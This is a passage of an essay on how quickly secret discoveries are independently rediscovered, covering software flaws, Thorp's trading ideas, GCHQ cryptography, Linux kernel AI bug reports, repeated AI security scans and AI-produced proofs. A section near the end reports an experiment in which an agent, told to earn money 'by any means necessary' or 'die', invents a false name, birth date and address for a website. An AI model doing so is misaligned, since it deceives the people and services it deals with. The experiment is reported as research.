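*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) mentions Heartbleed, a flaw in the free program OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's web traffic. The flaw went unnoticed for about three years, and then a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it within days of each other. If discoveries had happened independently, about once every three years on average, the chance of a second within a week of the first would have been only about 0.6%.

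### Measurements from secret software flaws

Nobody keeps a register of secret trading strategies, so the best measurements of rediscovery come from software security. A zero-day vulnerability is a security flaw that the software's maker has not yet fixed. Someone who knows about one can write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break into computers. Governments keep collections of these flaws for spying, and critics want them to report the flaws so that companies can fix them. The strength of the critics' case depends partly on how soon someone else would find the same flaw.

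In their RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) analysed records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, all from a private research group that finds software flaws and writes exploits for them. For 127 of these, they could measure how long the flaw stayed secret before someone outside the group published it. The median was 5.07 years. A quarter of the flaws lasted less than 1.51 years, and a quarter lasted more than 9.53.

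About half of the 127 flaws were still secret when the study ended, so Ablon and Bogart had to estimate the average life. They fitted a model with a constant rate of discovery, like the one above, and got 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8. The model fits fairly well. With a mean of 6.9 years, it predicts a median of 4.8 years and quartiles of 2.0 and 9.6.

A software flaw can stay hidden for several years even when many people are looking. Experts told Ablon and Bogart that they estimated there were 300 to 3,000 highly skilled researchers worldwide. The average life of a flaw was 6.9 years, so if 1,000 people had been searching for each one with equal chances, one person working alone would have needed an average of 6,900 years to find it. The real figure is lower because few researchers examine the same software, but the flaws were evidently very hard for any one person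 to find. Ten times as many searchers would have cut the average life to about eight months.

Ablon and Bogart also looked at the collection year by year. In the median year, outsiders found and published 5.76% of the flaws that were still secret. If a fraction p of secrets lose their exclusivity each year, the half-life is

ln 2 / −ln(1 − p)

At 5.7% a year, the half-life is about 12 years, more than twice the median life of 5.07 years in the same report. The two figures come from different samples. The yearly percentages include flaws that had disappeared when programmers rewrote the code, and others whose status was uncertain. The sample of 127 leaves out these flaws and all the years in which nobody found them, which makes secrets look shorter-lived. But the median year understates the long-run rate if outsiders find many flaws in a few years, and the percentages did vary a great deal.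 The true half-life for this collection was probably between 5 and 12 years.

A secret can also become useless before anybody finds it. Of the 207 flaws in Ablon and Bogart's records, outsiders had published 75 and code revisions had removed only 21, which suggests that rediscovery was more common. Researchers had told them the opposite, that most of their exploits stopped working because the code changed. A trading strategy can also stop working when an exchange changes its rules or the people on the losing side change their habits.

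### Flaws that two people reported

Herr and colleagues instead measured rediscovery by collecting serious flaws reported to the makers of four widely used programs and counting how many had reports from two or more independent parties. The first version of their paper, in July 2017, put the rate at 15 to 20% a year, according to CyberScoop's *Study: Zero-days rediscovered much faster*. That rate would mean a half-life of only three to four years.

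In the first version, Herr and colleagues mistakenly relied on duplicate labels in the database for Google's Chrome browser. Many of these duplicates were the same flaw reported twice by Google's own automatic testing system or by a single person. Later that summer, at a conference panel with Ablon, Herr showed a corrected overall rate of 10.1%. After checking the Chrome duplicates by hand, Herr and colleagues settled in October on 12.7%, or 340 flaws out of 2,679. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for the Firefox browser, 21.9% for the Android operating system and 3.5% for OpenSSL.

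| Measurement | Share found again, read as a yearly rate | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, median year | 5.7% | 12 years |
| Herr and colleagues, revised | 12.7% | 5 years |
| Herr and colleagues, first version | 15–20% | 3–4 years |

The revised half-life of five years matches Ablon and Bogart's median, but the match means little because the half-life was calculated by treating 12.7% as a yearly rate. That figure is the share of flaws that a second party reported at any time before the flaw became public, often because the maker had released a fix. After that, nobody has much reason to report the flaw again.

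Second reports became much less frequent after the first month. For Android, a second party had reported 13.9% of flaws within a month of the first report. If the same share of the remaining flaws had been reported again each month, the total would have reached 83% within a year, but it reached only 21.9%. For Chrome, it rose from 6.9% after a month to 10.2% after a year. Part of the slowdown is a real drop in rediscovery, since people find the easy flaws first, but part of it occurs because people stop reporting flaws once they are fixed. Herr and colleagues' data therefore can't show how long a flaw would have stayed exclusive if its first finder had kept quiet.

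The flaws also differed. Ablon and Bogart's group looked for flaws useful for breaking into computers, and skilled people often found them by studying the code. Dave Aitel, who ran a security company, objected that many of the flaws in Herr and colleagues' data seemed to come from fuzzing, a fairly basic technique in which a program feeds random input to software until it crashes. Anyone with a similar fuzzer may find the same flaws. Figures from Bugcrowd, a company that pays people to report flaws, also suggest that harder finds have fewer duplicates. People reported 17% of the flaws in its most serious category more than once, compared with 26 to 28% in the next two categories.

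Neither study could detect a second finder who also kept the flaw secret. Ablon and Bogart counted a flaw as secret until somebody published it, even if a foreign government had been using it for years. This is a serious gap when applying the results to trading, because a rival who finds a profitable strategy will usually keep quiet and use it. Exclusive periods are therefore probably shorter than these half-lives suggest, at least for secrets that are as hard to find as these flaws and have as many people looking for them.

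### Cases from finance and cryptography

In 1967 the mathematician Edward Thorp found a formula for the value of an option, which gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. He used the formula to invest, and from 1969 he did so through a hedge fund. He told only a few employees about it. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published the same formula in 1973, and it is now named after them.

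The exclusive period was shorter than six years. In *Putting the Cards on the Table* (2011), an interview with the Journal of Investment Consulting, Thorp recalled that Black and Scholes first tried to publish their paper in 1970 but had trouble getting a journal to accept it. The rediscovery was also not fully independent, because Thorp had published the hedging method that led to the formula, though he kept the formula itself secret. Black sent Thorp an early copy of the paper with a letter explaining that he and Scholes had taken an idea from Thorp's 1967 book *Beat the Market* one step further.

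Thorp's fund made other discoveries that academics or rivals later repeated. In 1974 he took about an hour to program a solution for the American put, an option to sell that the owner can use at any time before it expires. Some months later he brought the results to a dinner with Black, ready to explain them, but put them back in his briefcase when Black described how hard the problem was and said that nobody had solved it. Academics published solutions around 1977, but the Chicago options exchange had delayed trading in these options until about the same time, so the fund earned little or nothing from its three-year lead.

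Around the end of 1979, a researcher at Edward Thorp's fund found that the shares that had fallen most in the past month tended to do better than those that had risen most. Buying the first group and betting against the second would have returned about 20% a year. The fund was already earning that much with less risk, so it put the idea aside. Gerry Bamberger at the bank Morgan Stanley found the same principle in 1982, and later went into business with Thorp to trade on it.

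These dates come largely from Thorp's recollections decades later. Some evidence from the time supports his claim to the option formula, because he wrote up his own version for a conference almost as soon as he received Black and Scholes's paper.

The best-documented rediscoveries come from cryptography, where governments eventually released their files. Public-key cryptography lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a different key that unlocks it. James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ proposed in 1970 that such a system was possible. According to *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, his colleague Clifford Cocks described a practical method in 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, described a second in 1974. A short NSA tribute, *Clifford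 Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, credits Ellis with the 1973 method, but other accounts, including one in The Aperiodical, credit Cocks.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea in 1976, with a method very like Williamson's. A year later, a team at MIT announced essentially the same method as Cocks's. GCHQ did not reveal its work until 1997, and Diffie accepts that the two groups made the discovery in parallel, as Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports. GCHQ therefore kept its secret for 27 years but had exclusive knowledge of the idea for only about six. It may not have gained much in that time. Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret* describes the agency as hesitant to use the method because it was unsure the method was safe.

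Outsiders took longer to rediscover a cryptographic secret at IBM. In the early 1970s the company designed the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977. Coppersmith (1994), one of the designers, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team had known since 1974 about a powerful way of breaking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis.

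The attack uses pairs of messages that differ in a way the codebreaker has chosen. At each stage, the cipher mixes part of the secret key, k, into both messages with an operation written ⊕, which has the property that

(m ⊕ k) ⊕ (m′ ⊕ k) = m ⊕ m′

The key cancels out, so the codebreaker knows how the two messages differ after the mixing, without knowing the key. The cipher then passes both messages through a set of tables. Some input differences produce a particular output difference more often than chance would predict. The codebreaker can work out the key by looking for these patterns in a huge number of pairs. IBM chose its tables to make the patterns weak, and the attack on the full cipher is impractical because it needs about 2^47 chosen messages.

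After discussions with the US National Security Agency, IBM did not publish its reasons for choosing the tables, because they would have revealed the attack. Outsiders took 14 years to rediscover it. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began working on the technique in 1988, and Sean Murphy published it in 1990, shortly before they did. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, by Biham and Shamir, describes an attack that could break a version of the cipher with half the usual number of stages in a few minutes on a personal computer. The secret lasted that long even though IBM's tables had been public since the 1970s.

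| Discovery | First found | Found by others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option formula | 1967 | By 1970 | 3 years |
| American put | 1974 | About 1977 | 3 years |
| Trading on last month's winners and losers | 1979–80 | 1982 | 2–3 years |
| Idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years |
| Cocks's method | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Williamson's method | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1988 | 14 years |

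The median gap is three years. But we know about these discoveries only because the first finder eventually disclosed them, usually after somebody else had published. The table cannot include secrets that nobody has rediscovered and whose owners have never mentioned them.

### Multiple discovery in science

The sociologist Robert K. Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that independent rediscovery is the normal pattern in science. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Merton thought that a discovery becomes likely once the knowledge it depends on is available. He also thought that many discoveries with only one known finder would have had others if the first publication had not caused everyone else to stop working on the problem.

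Secret discoveries offer a rough test of Merton's idea, because no publication stops other people from working on the same problem. The GCHQ case fits his prediction well. Other people independently made three of its secret discoveries within six years. If GCHQ had published them, each would have looked like the work of a single finder.

Critics usually object that famous duplicates are a biased sample, because historians write about priority disputes and a list of duplicates leaves out everything that only one person ever found. A calculation shows how misleading such a list can be. Merton and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two finders and 51 had three. Suppose that the number of finders for each possible discovery follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent chance events, with mean μ. The ratio of discoveries with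 three finders to those with two should then be μ/3. The observed ratio is 51/179, or 0.285, so μ is about 0.85.

With that mean, 21% of possible discoveries have two or more finders, 36% have exactly one, and 43% have none. Nearly two-thirds of the discoveries actually made would therefore have a single finder, and a list of multiple discoveries omits all of these. The estimate is crude because historians may be more likely to notice a discovery with three finders than one with two, which would make μ too high, while publication discourages later finders, which makes μ too low.

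Merton's cases are also mostly problems that many scientists considered important. Only a handful of people may be looking for a pattern in the price of an obscure commodity, and in the simple model the exclusive period is inversely proportional to the number of people looking.

### Why a few secrets last for decades

So far the model has treated all secrets as equally hard to find. Suppose instead that rivals, taken together, find 90% of secrets at a rate of 1 a year and the other 10% at a rate of 0.02 a year. The easy ones last one year on average and the hard ones last 50. Out of 1,000 secrets, the numbers still exclusive would be:

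| Years since first finding | Easy secrets left | Hard secrets left | Share that are hard | Chance of losing exclusivity in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 10% | 57% |
| 1 | 331 | 98 | 23% | 49% |
| 2 | 122 | 96 | 44% | 36% |
| 3 | 45 | 94 | 68% | 22% |
| 5 | 6 | 90 | 94% | 6% |
| 10 | 0 | 82 | Over 99% | 2% |

After five years, 94% of the surviving secrets are hard ones, though only 10% were hard at the start. Someone who studies long-lived secrets, such as IBM's attack or whatever lies behind Medallion's profits, will therefore see almost only hard ones and learn little about a typical secret. The hard secrets also raise the mean exclusive period for all 1,000 secrets to 5.9 years, although half lose their exclusivity within ten months.

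The proportions in this example are invented, and the software data only modestly support such large differences between secrets. In Ablon and Bogart's sample, outsiders found flaws at a rate of about 0.19 a year until they had found a quarter of them, then 0.11 a year until they had found half, and 0.16 a year until they had found three-quarters. If the flaws had been a mixture as extreme as the one in the table, the rate would have kept falling. But the group had already selected its flaws for quality, so few of them may have been easy to find. Seven exploits that it bought from outsiders and later lost had lasted only about 1.4 years on average.

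It is hard to tell in advance which secrets will last. Ablon and Bogart compared flaws by type, software affected, whether the code was public, and the kind of attack they allowed, and found no statistically significant difference in how long they lasted. Their sample was small, so they could have missed a real difference. A former manager of exploit writers suggested that the best sign that a flaw would last was that other researchers had already searched the same area thoroughly and missed it.

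A secret's age is evidence of the same kind. In the example, a new secret stays exclusive for an average of 5.9 years, but one that is still exclusive after five years lasts an average of 47 more, because it is probably hard to find. The owner of an old secret can rely on this only if they can tell that nobody else is using it, and only if searching doesn't get faster. A new tool, such as a capable AI agent, could make a hard secret easy to find, and the secret's age would then no longer indicate how much longer it will last.

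## How fast AI agents find the same things

Because of AI, security flaws already stay secret for less time in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on servers and Android phones. The kernel's code is public, so anyone can ask an AI model to look for flaws in it. In 2026, so many people did this that several often reported the same flaw.

### Duplicate reports in the Linux kernel

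Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer, said in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) on April 3 that the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week two years earlier. Since the start of 2026, it had received five to ten a day, most of them correct. Every day, the team also saw two people find the same bug with the same or slightly different tools, which he said had "never happened before".

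In May, Linus Torvalds called the private security list for Linux, which he created, "almost entirely unmanageable". According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*, he blamed people who run the same AI tools on the same code and cannot see what others have already reported. Some reported bugs that the maintainers had fixed weeks before.

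The Linux kernel's security team now tells people to treat any flaw they found with AI as public, because such flaws "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day" (*Security bugs*, Linux kernel documentation). In one case, a second person reported a flaw nine hours after the first. If flaws still lasted 6.9 years on average, as in Ablon and Bogart's data from before AI, the chance of a second report that soon would have been about one in 6,700. But the case is famous because the gap was so short, and news of a related flaw had probably drawn both people to the same part of the code.

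Tarreau's figures allow a rough estimate of how long these flaws stay exclusive. One duplicate a day among five to ten reports means that between 11% and 25% of flaws have a second finder. If maintainers typically take two weeks to fix a flaw, the half-life of exclusivity is between five and twelve weeks, and if they take four weeks, it is twice as long. Herr and colleagues' older data give a comparable half-life of about five years.

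More reports would produce more duplicates even if the tools had nothing in common. Each report can match any of the others, so the number of matches grows with the square of the number of reports. The kernel team was receiving about 21 times as many reports as two years earlier, so it should have expected about 440 times as many duplicates. At that ratio, one duplicate a day in 2026 corresponds to one every 14 or 15 months in 2024, so a maintainer could easily forget there had been any.

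The timing is better evidence that people are searching in similar ways. If second reports arrived at random over two weeks, about one in 14 would come within a day of the first. If they often come on the same day, something, such as the release of a new model, is probably prompting people to look in the same place at once. However, the security team gives no count, so "often" is only its impression.

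Many of these bugs may also have been easy to find. Tarreau (2026) wrote in *Documentation*, a set of proposed changes to the kernel's rules, that most of the reported problems were ordinary bugs, not security flaws. But these figures, like the older ones, leave out anyone who secretly uses a flaw.

### The same scan five times

The kernel reports come from many people using different tools, so they can't show how often one model finds the same thing twice. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*. They work for Snyk, which sells software for finding security flaws. They had five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models each scan each of ten small web applications five times, with identical instructions. With 50 runs of Snyk's own program, this made 300 scans.

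Snyk's program reported 44 flaws, which served as the reference list. When a Claude configuration found one of these flaws, it usually found it in all five runs. This was true of 134 of the 158 findings that matched the list. A flaw counts once for each configuration that found it, so a flaw that all five configurations found counts five times.

The other 161 findings varied much more, and 80 of them appeared in only one run. The last column of the table gives the numbers to expect if each of these findings had a 41% chance of appearing in any run, which would produce the same average.

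| Runs in which a finding appeared | Findings outside the reference list | Expected with equal chances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 43 |
| 2 | 24 | 60 |
| 3 | 23 | 42 |
| 4 | 12 | 14 |
| 5 | 22 | 2 |

Far too many findings appeared in all five runs or in only one for every finding to have been equally likely. Some discoveries are nearly certain for every copy of a model, and others are rare enough that most copies miss them. The fifth runs were still producing rare findings. One-off findings were equally likely to come from any run, so the fifth runs of all the configurations together contributed about 16 of the 80.

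Tal and colleagues did not check all of these findings, so many may be false. Agreement between copies of a model is poor evidence that a finding is right. In one application, all 25 Claude runs wrongly reported a flaw in code that looked like a database query but never sent one. In another, all 25 reported a flaw that was probably real, though it was missing from the reference list.

The 85% repetition rate also applies only to flaws that a conventional program can find by following rules. These flaws may be easier to find than average, and flaws in such small applications may be too. The models also varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort had 60 findings outside the list, 37 of which appeared in only one run. Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort had five, and each appeared at least twice.

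### What more copies can find

If one run of a model finds a strategy with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent runs finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1/1,000 and n = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%.

| Chance that one run finds it | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.99% |
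| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Zero | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These probabilities determine how long a strategy stays exclusive. A competitor that makes 100 runs a day will take ten days on average to find a strategy with a 1 in 1,000 chance per run, but 27 years if the chance is 1 in 1,000,000. A strategy that half of all runs find is unlikely to stay secret for even a day once competitors have the model and think to ask.

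The bottom row of the table is a blind spot that all copies share. If no copy would ever think of an idea, a million copies won't find it. Snyk's data contain something close to this. Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort matched 25 of the 44 reference flaws, and it found the same 25 in each of its five runs, so the four repeats added nothing from the list. Each of the two Sonnet configurations matched 36, so another model from the same company found at least 11 of the 19 flaws that the Opus configuration missed.

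A million copies of one AI are therefore much less useful for finding strategies than a million different researchers. Running more copies than a competitor can uncover sooner the strategies that the model rarely generates, but it doesn't remove the model's blind spots. Competitors who use the same model share these blind spots, so they are also unlikely to find a strategy that a person or a different model discovered there.

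Runs can also fail together without having a permanent blind spot. Suppose a firm chooses one data set for all its agents, and there is a 50% chance that the data contain no sign of the strategy. The firm's chance of success is then at most 50%, no matter how many agents it uses. Giving half the agents a different data set could help more than doubling their number would.

### Models from different companies

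The overlap is probably smaller if a competitor uses a different company's model. The security newsletter tl;dr sec describes a comparison of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 by Greptile, which sells AI code review. Each model was relatively weak at catching the kinds of mistake that its own company's models tended to make. Claude's code tended to have wrong data or missing behaviour, which GPT was better at catching. Code from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had more semantic errors and more mistakes in handling failures, which Claude was better at catching.

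Greptile has a commercial interest in this result, because it now sells a feature that sends code to the other company's model for review. Some of the difference also came from conflicting instructions that emphasised a narrow scope, which led GPT to leave out some bugs it had detected. Rewriting the instructions removes this kind of blind spot.

Suppose one company's model finds a secret strategy in 1 of 100 runs and another's finds it in 1 of 100,000. At 100 runs a day, a competitor would take one day on average with the first model and 1,000 days with the second. How long the strategy stays exclusive would then depend mostly on whether any competitor has the first model. These figures are invented, and we can't infer from Greptile's comparison or Snyk's scans how large such differences are for business ideas.

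### One question, one model, two proofs

In several cases in mathematics, AI systems have found the same thing within days or hours of each other. Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* describes one from July 2026. Two groups submitted papers three hours apart with essentially the same result on unclonable encryption, which uses quantum physics to stop anyone from turning one encrypted message into two usable copies. Both groups credited the main ideas to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which OpenAI had just released.

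The groups used the model differently. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, let it work for two hours at a time and then redirected it when necessary. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai ran it inside a system that the University of California, Los Angeles, had built to propose and criticise solutions. Ragavan had tried and failed to solve the problem a couple of years earlier, so the new model is probably why he succeeded this time.

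However, Ragavan and Sahai had heard the question at the same talk earlier that month, so they did not choose it independently. The three hours may also understate the gap between the discoveries. Ragavan sent his proof to a friend, a student of Ananth's, who learned of the other proof that day, so either group may have hurried to submit. The case does show that two people who give one model the same question can both have an answer within a month, even if they use the model in quite different ways.

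### When a rumour starts the search

A competitor with capable agents may need only a hint to begin. Schneier (2026) warned in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* that an AI agent can find a security flaw from just a rumour that it exists. Something similar happened in mathematics in September 2026 with one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize.

OpenAI heard on September 1 that somebody had solved two of these problems. It responded by setting an internal model to work on all the open ones, according to Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). About 88 hours after launching the first agents, OpenAI had a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the effort at roughly 10,000 agents and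 "millions of dollars".

The rumour came from work by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. They had spent almost a year on closely related problems, with a lot of help from Claude and Codex, and had a breakthrough on August 15. OpenAI's agents finished three weeks later. The two groups did not prove exactly the same things, so this is an example of rapid pursuit more than exact rediscovery.

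How much OpenAI knew is in dispute. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI already had a team on the problem and turned to an often-ignored part of it after learning of the pair's work. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents had not seen the work before publication, and that the proofs differ significantly. But it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

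This last possibility would be a new kind of leak. A firm that develops a strategy with another company's AI model gives that company a record of its research, and the company may use it to train later versions of the model. Axios notes that OpenAI does not by default train on data from its business customers. A firm can also avoid the risk by running a model on its own computers.

A hint can greatly shorten the exclusive period, even if it reveals no details of the method. In the earlier example, 100 runs a day took 27 years on average to find a strategy with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per run. If a hint shows the agents where to look and raises the chance to 1 in 1,000, they need ten days on average. The court hearing that linked Jane Street's strategy to Indian options gave this sort of hint.

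Sometimes competitors only need to learn that a problem is worth trying. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, reports that when other models were then tried on the same problems, they found proofs they could already have found before Astra. Nobody had successfully used them on these problems. Some secret strategies may survive for the same reason, even though competitors' AI systems could find them.

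### The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI solved the same famous problem, apparently within a few hours of each other. The problem was Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that two classes of calculation, VP and VNP, are different. One way to prove it is to show that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in December that Anthropic had published a proof and that OpenAI had published another a few hours later.

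The two uploads were 3 hours 47 minutes apart, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), but OpenAI says it had the result on November 6, about two and a half weeks before publication. It gave no evidence for this. Neither company revealed how long its model had worked on the problem.

OpenAI very likely produced its proof before seeing Anthropic's. Its proof came with 440,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and OpenAI had needed 17 hours to write and check the Lean version of its Navier–Stokes proof. Both companies therefore probably had a proof before either published, and OpenAI may have released its own because Anthropic had gone first. The discoveries could have been hours or weeks apart.

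The proofs are probably not copies, but they may not be fully independent. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought the techniques looked similar from what he had understood so far. Both proofs use a kind of compression and end with a classic argument called diagonalisation. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps.

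They also reach different results. For an n-by-n table, Anthropic proved that the number of steps must be at least exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), where Ω means "at least a constant times". OpenAI proved a weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, but its paper also covers calculations that only approximate the permanent. If one company had copied the other, we would expect closer agreement. But Anthropic's paper cites an OpenAI manuscript, so Anthropic's model had at least some of OpenAI's work available. Both models could also draw on the same decades of published mathematics.

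Even a gap of several weeks would be much shorter than the 47 years the problem had been open, or the two to six years outsiders took to repeat GCHQ's discoveries in cryptography. But the problem was famous and the two companies were competing to solve problems of this kind, whereas rivals looking for a secret strategy usually do not know what question to ask.

### From software flaws to business strategies

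Software flaws and mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check. The kernel's security team asks everyone who reports a flaw to include a way to reproduce it, and doesn't count a problem as a security flaw if nobody can reproduce it. An agent can run such a test within minutes and move on to the next idea.

Confirming a trading signal takes much more evidence. At Medallion's win rate, a $1 bet gains 1.5 cents on average, with a standard deviation of about $1. For the average gain to be two standard errors above zero, a trader needs (2 / 0.015)², or about 17,800 independent trades. A strategy that makes 1,000 trades a day would reach that number in 18 days, while one that makes ten a month would take 148 years.

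AI agents can produce candidate signals faster, but they can't speed up the arrival of new market evidence, and testing more candidates raises the amount of evidence needed. If agents test 1,000 worthless signals, about 23 will pass a test of two standard errors by luck. To expect only one to pass, the agents need a threshold of about 3.1 standard errors, which takes more than 42,000 trades to reach with the same edge. With a million candidates, the threshold is about 4.75, which takes 100,000 trades.

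Agents can get some of this evidence from old price records, which are widely available for public markets. Rediscovery could then be nearly as fast as in software, because every competitor's agents can test the same signals on the same day. But they can also make the same mistakes, much as all 25 Claude runs reported the same nonexistent flaw, because a pattern that fits the past by chance looks equally convincing to everyone with the same data.

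Other strategies require real experiments. A trader cannot learn from price records exactly how the market will respond to orders that nobody has placed, which is why Jane Street says it risked a lot of money on test trades. A company with a new product has to wait to see whether customers buy it. If competitors can afford only a few such experiments, they will leave many ideas untested, and a good one may stay exclusive for longer.

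Slow feedback alone does not protect whoever finds a strategy first. Suppose two firms each need six months to test a strategy, and the second has the idea a week after the first. The first firm will use the strategy alone for only a week. It gets a longer lead only if the second firm needs more time for its tests, or starts them only after seeing the first firm succeed.

Private data slow rediscovery the most. If a strategy depends on a company's own sales records, agents without those records cannot find it by making more runs. A record of failed experiments can help in a similar way, since its owner knows which ideas to skip. In both cases, having many agents becomes an advantage only once the data have leaked or a competitor has collected something similar. The kernel evidence is therefore a reasonable guide to how fast agents rediscover strategies that use public data and can be tested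 immediately, but it probably overstates the speed for most others.

### Two agents told to earn money

Agents that choose their own way to make money may also begin with the same ideas. In *Asking agents to make money to survive*, Chopra told two agents to earn money "by any means necessary" and said they would die if they ran out of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. One started with 10,000 tokens and the other with a million. Both looked at much the same options, including freelance jobs, rewards for reporting software bugs, paid surveys, sign-up bonuses and websites that give away small amounts of cryptocurrency.

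They then behaved differently, though neither earned anything. The agent with fewer tokens ruled out anything it could not finish within its token budget, and refused to cheat. The other explored more widely and invented a name, birth date and address when asked for its identity on a website.

Two runs are too few to measure how similar agents' choices are. A third AI model simulated the internet for both agents and wrote their search results, so the similarity may have come partly from that model. Both agents also suspected they were in a simulation, which may have changed how they acted. Almost anyone without money or special knowledge would consider the options they listed, and none is a secret strategy.

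A more useful experiment would follow the design of Snyk's scans. Researchers could give thousands of agents, built on several companies' models, the same market data and a testing budget, then count how many agents found each profitable strategy. Strategies that only one or two agents found would be the best candidates for a lasting edge, provided they still worked on data the agents had not seen.

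## What has happened to returns where investors use AI

Hedge funds were using AI to find trading signals years before people began asking chatbots which shares to buy, and their returns are on record. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026) studied 7,896 American hedge funds with returns from 2005 to 2024 in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*. They classed a fund as AI-driven only if its strategy description explicitly mentioned using AI to make predictions and generate trading signals.

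Before 2017, AI-driven funds earned about 0.50 percentage points a month more than other hedge funds, or roughly 6 percentage points a year. In later years the difference was too small to distinguish from zero, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), the NBER's summary of a paper it published. Funds that adopted AI early also lost their advantage, so weaker funds joining later cannot be the only reason the average fell.

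The early advantage seems to have come from the strategies rather than the management. Some firms run AI-driven and ordinary funds under the same management, and their AI-driven funds earned about 0.35 percentage points a month more.

A difference too small to detect may still be worth having. If the gap between the two groups varies by about 1 percentage point from month to month (a guess), its average over the 96 months from 2017 to 2024 has a standard error of 1/√96, or 0.10 points. A true advantage of 0.2 points a month could then go unnoticed. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025) estimates that hedge funds that adopted generative AI after ChatGPT's launch earned 0.15 to 0.29 points a month (1.8 to 3.5% a year) more than those that did not. Smaller and younger funds had no significant gain.

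### Why the advantage faded

AI-driven funds lost their advantage too early to fit well with Berk and Green's explanation, in which investors put money into successful funds until price impact uses up the excess return. These funds held only about 0.3 to 0.6% of American hedge fund assets from 2014 to 2020, and their share rose above 1% only after the advantage had gone. Most of them also trade in very liquid markets, where funds can invest large sums before price impact uses up their returns.

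Ordinary decay could explain most of the fall. If the advantage halves every 58 months, the rate Meng and Chen assume for signals without AI, it would shrink from 0.50 points to 0.12 in the ten years between the midpoints of the early and late periods. An advantage that small might be undetectable. This assumes that the funds did not replace their fading signals with equally good ones.

Luck may also have raised the early average. AI-driven funds managed very little money before 2013, and if there were only a few of them, one or two exceptional funds could have raised the average a lot.

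### How similar the funds were

The average correlation between the returns of two AI-driven funds was 0.021, compared with 0.124 for other funds with the same type of strategy. If AI-driven funds had all found the same signals, their returns should have moved together. *AI-driven investing*, a summary from the University of Melbourne, where one of the study's authors is based, concludes that these funds are not losing their advantage by copying one strategy.

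The low average correlation is good evidence against one big crowd, but it could also occur with many small ones. Imagine 99 funds in 33 groups of three, where the funds in each group are identical and the groups are uncorrelated. Only 99 of the 4,851 pairs have a correlation of 1 and the rest have a correlation of 0, so the average is 0.02, almost exactly what Chen, Sialm and Xu found. Yet every fund would have two copies. In the earlier example of a shared trade, two copies cut a trader's profit by 76%.

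The August 2025 abstract of *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (2025) reported that AI funds moved together more than other funds, but the 2026 abstract reports that they move together less. Neither explains the change. Because the result reversed, it probably depends on how one adjusts for the funds' shared exposure to markets, so it deserves less confidence than the decline in returns, which both versions report.

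Almost all of the data also come from before language models were good enough to trade. Funds that built their own forecasting systems in 2012 made many choices separately. Funds that now send the same company reports to the same two or three language models may behave more alike. Sury discusses this worry in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* and attributes it partly to research by the finance professor Alejandro Lopez-Lira.

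### What a fund's description leaves out

A fund with a secret method has little reason to describe it accurately. If it calls itself "quantitative" and doesn't mention machine learning, Chen, Sialm and Xu count it as a fund without AI. The funds they classify as AI-driven held about $12 billion in total in 2024. Renaissance's Medallion fund alone had about that much, and Duprey reports that Renaissance uses machine learning, so Chen, Sialm and Xu almost certainly left out the most successful fund of this kind.

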